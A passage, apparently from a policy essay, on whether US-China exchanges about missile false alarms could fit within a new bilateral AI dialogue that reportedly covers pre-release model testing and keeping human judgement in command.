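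Some Americans would object that safer warning systems make China's silo force more usable. Chinese officers might suspect that American advice was meant to slow their response, and military engineers in both countries would worry about revealing weaknesses. These objections are weaker when it comes to discussing past accidents. The United States has already declassified much about its false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and China could publish something comparable without exposing its current system.

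The new AI talks could host such an exchange, but Bessent's description suggests a different focus. He expects the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing before release mainly concerns commercial models. The channel for AI incidents might be more useful if it covered military systems, but neither government has said publicly whether a false missile warning would count as an incident. Even if it did, a Chinese officer who saw an alarm would have to reach an American within minutes and believe the American's assurance that no missile was coming.
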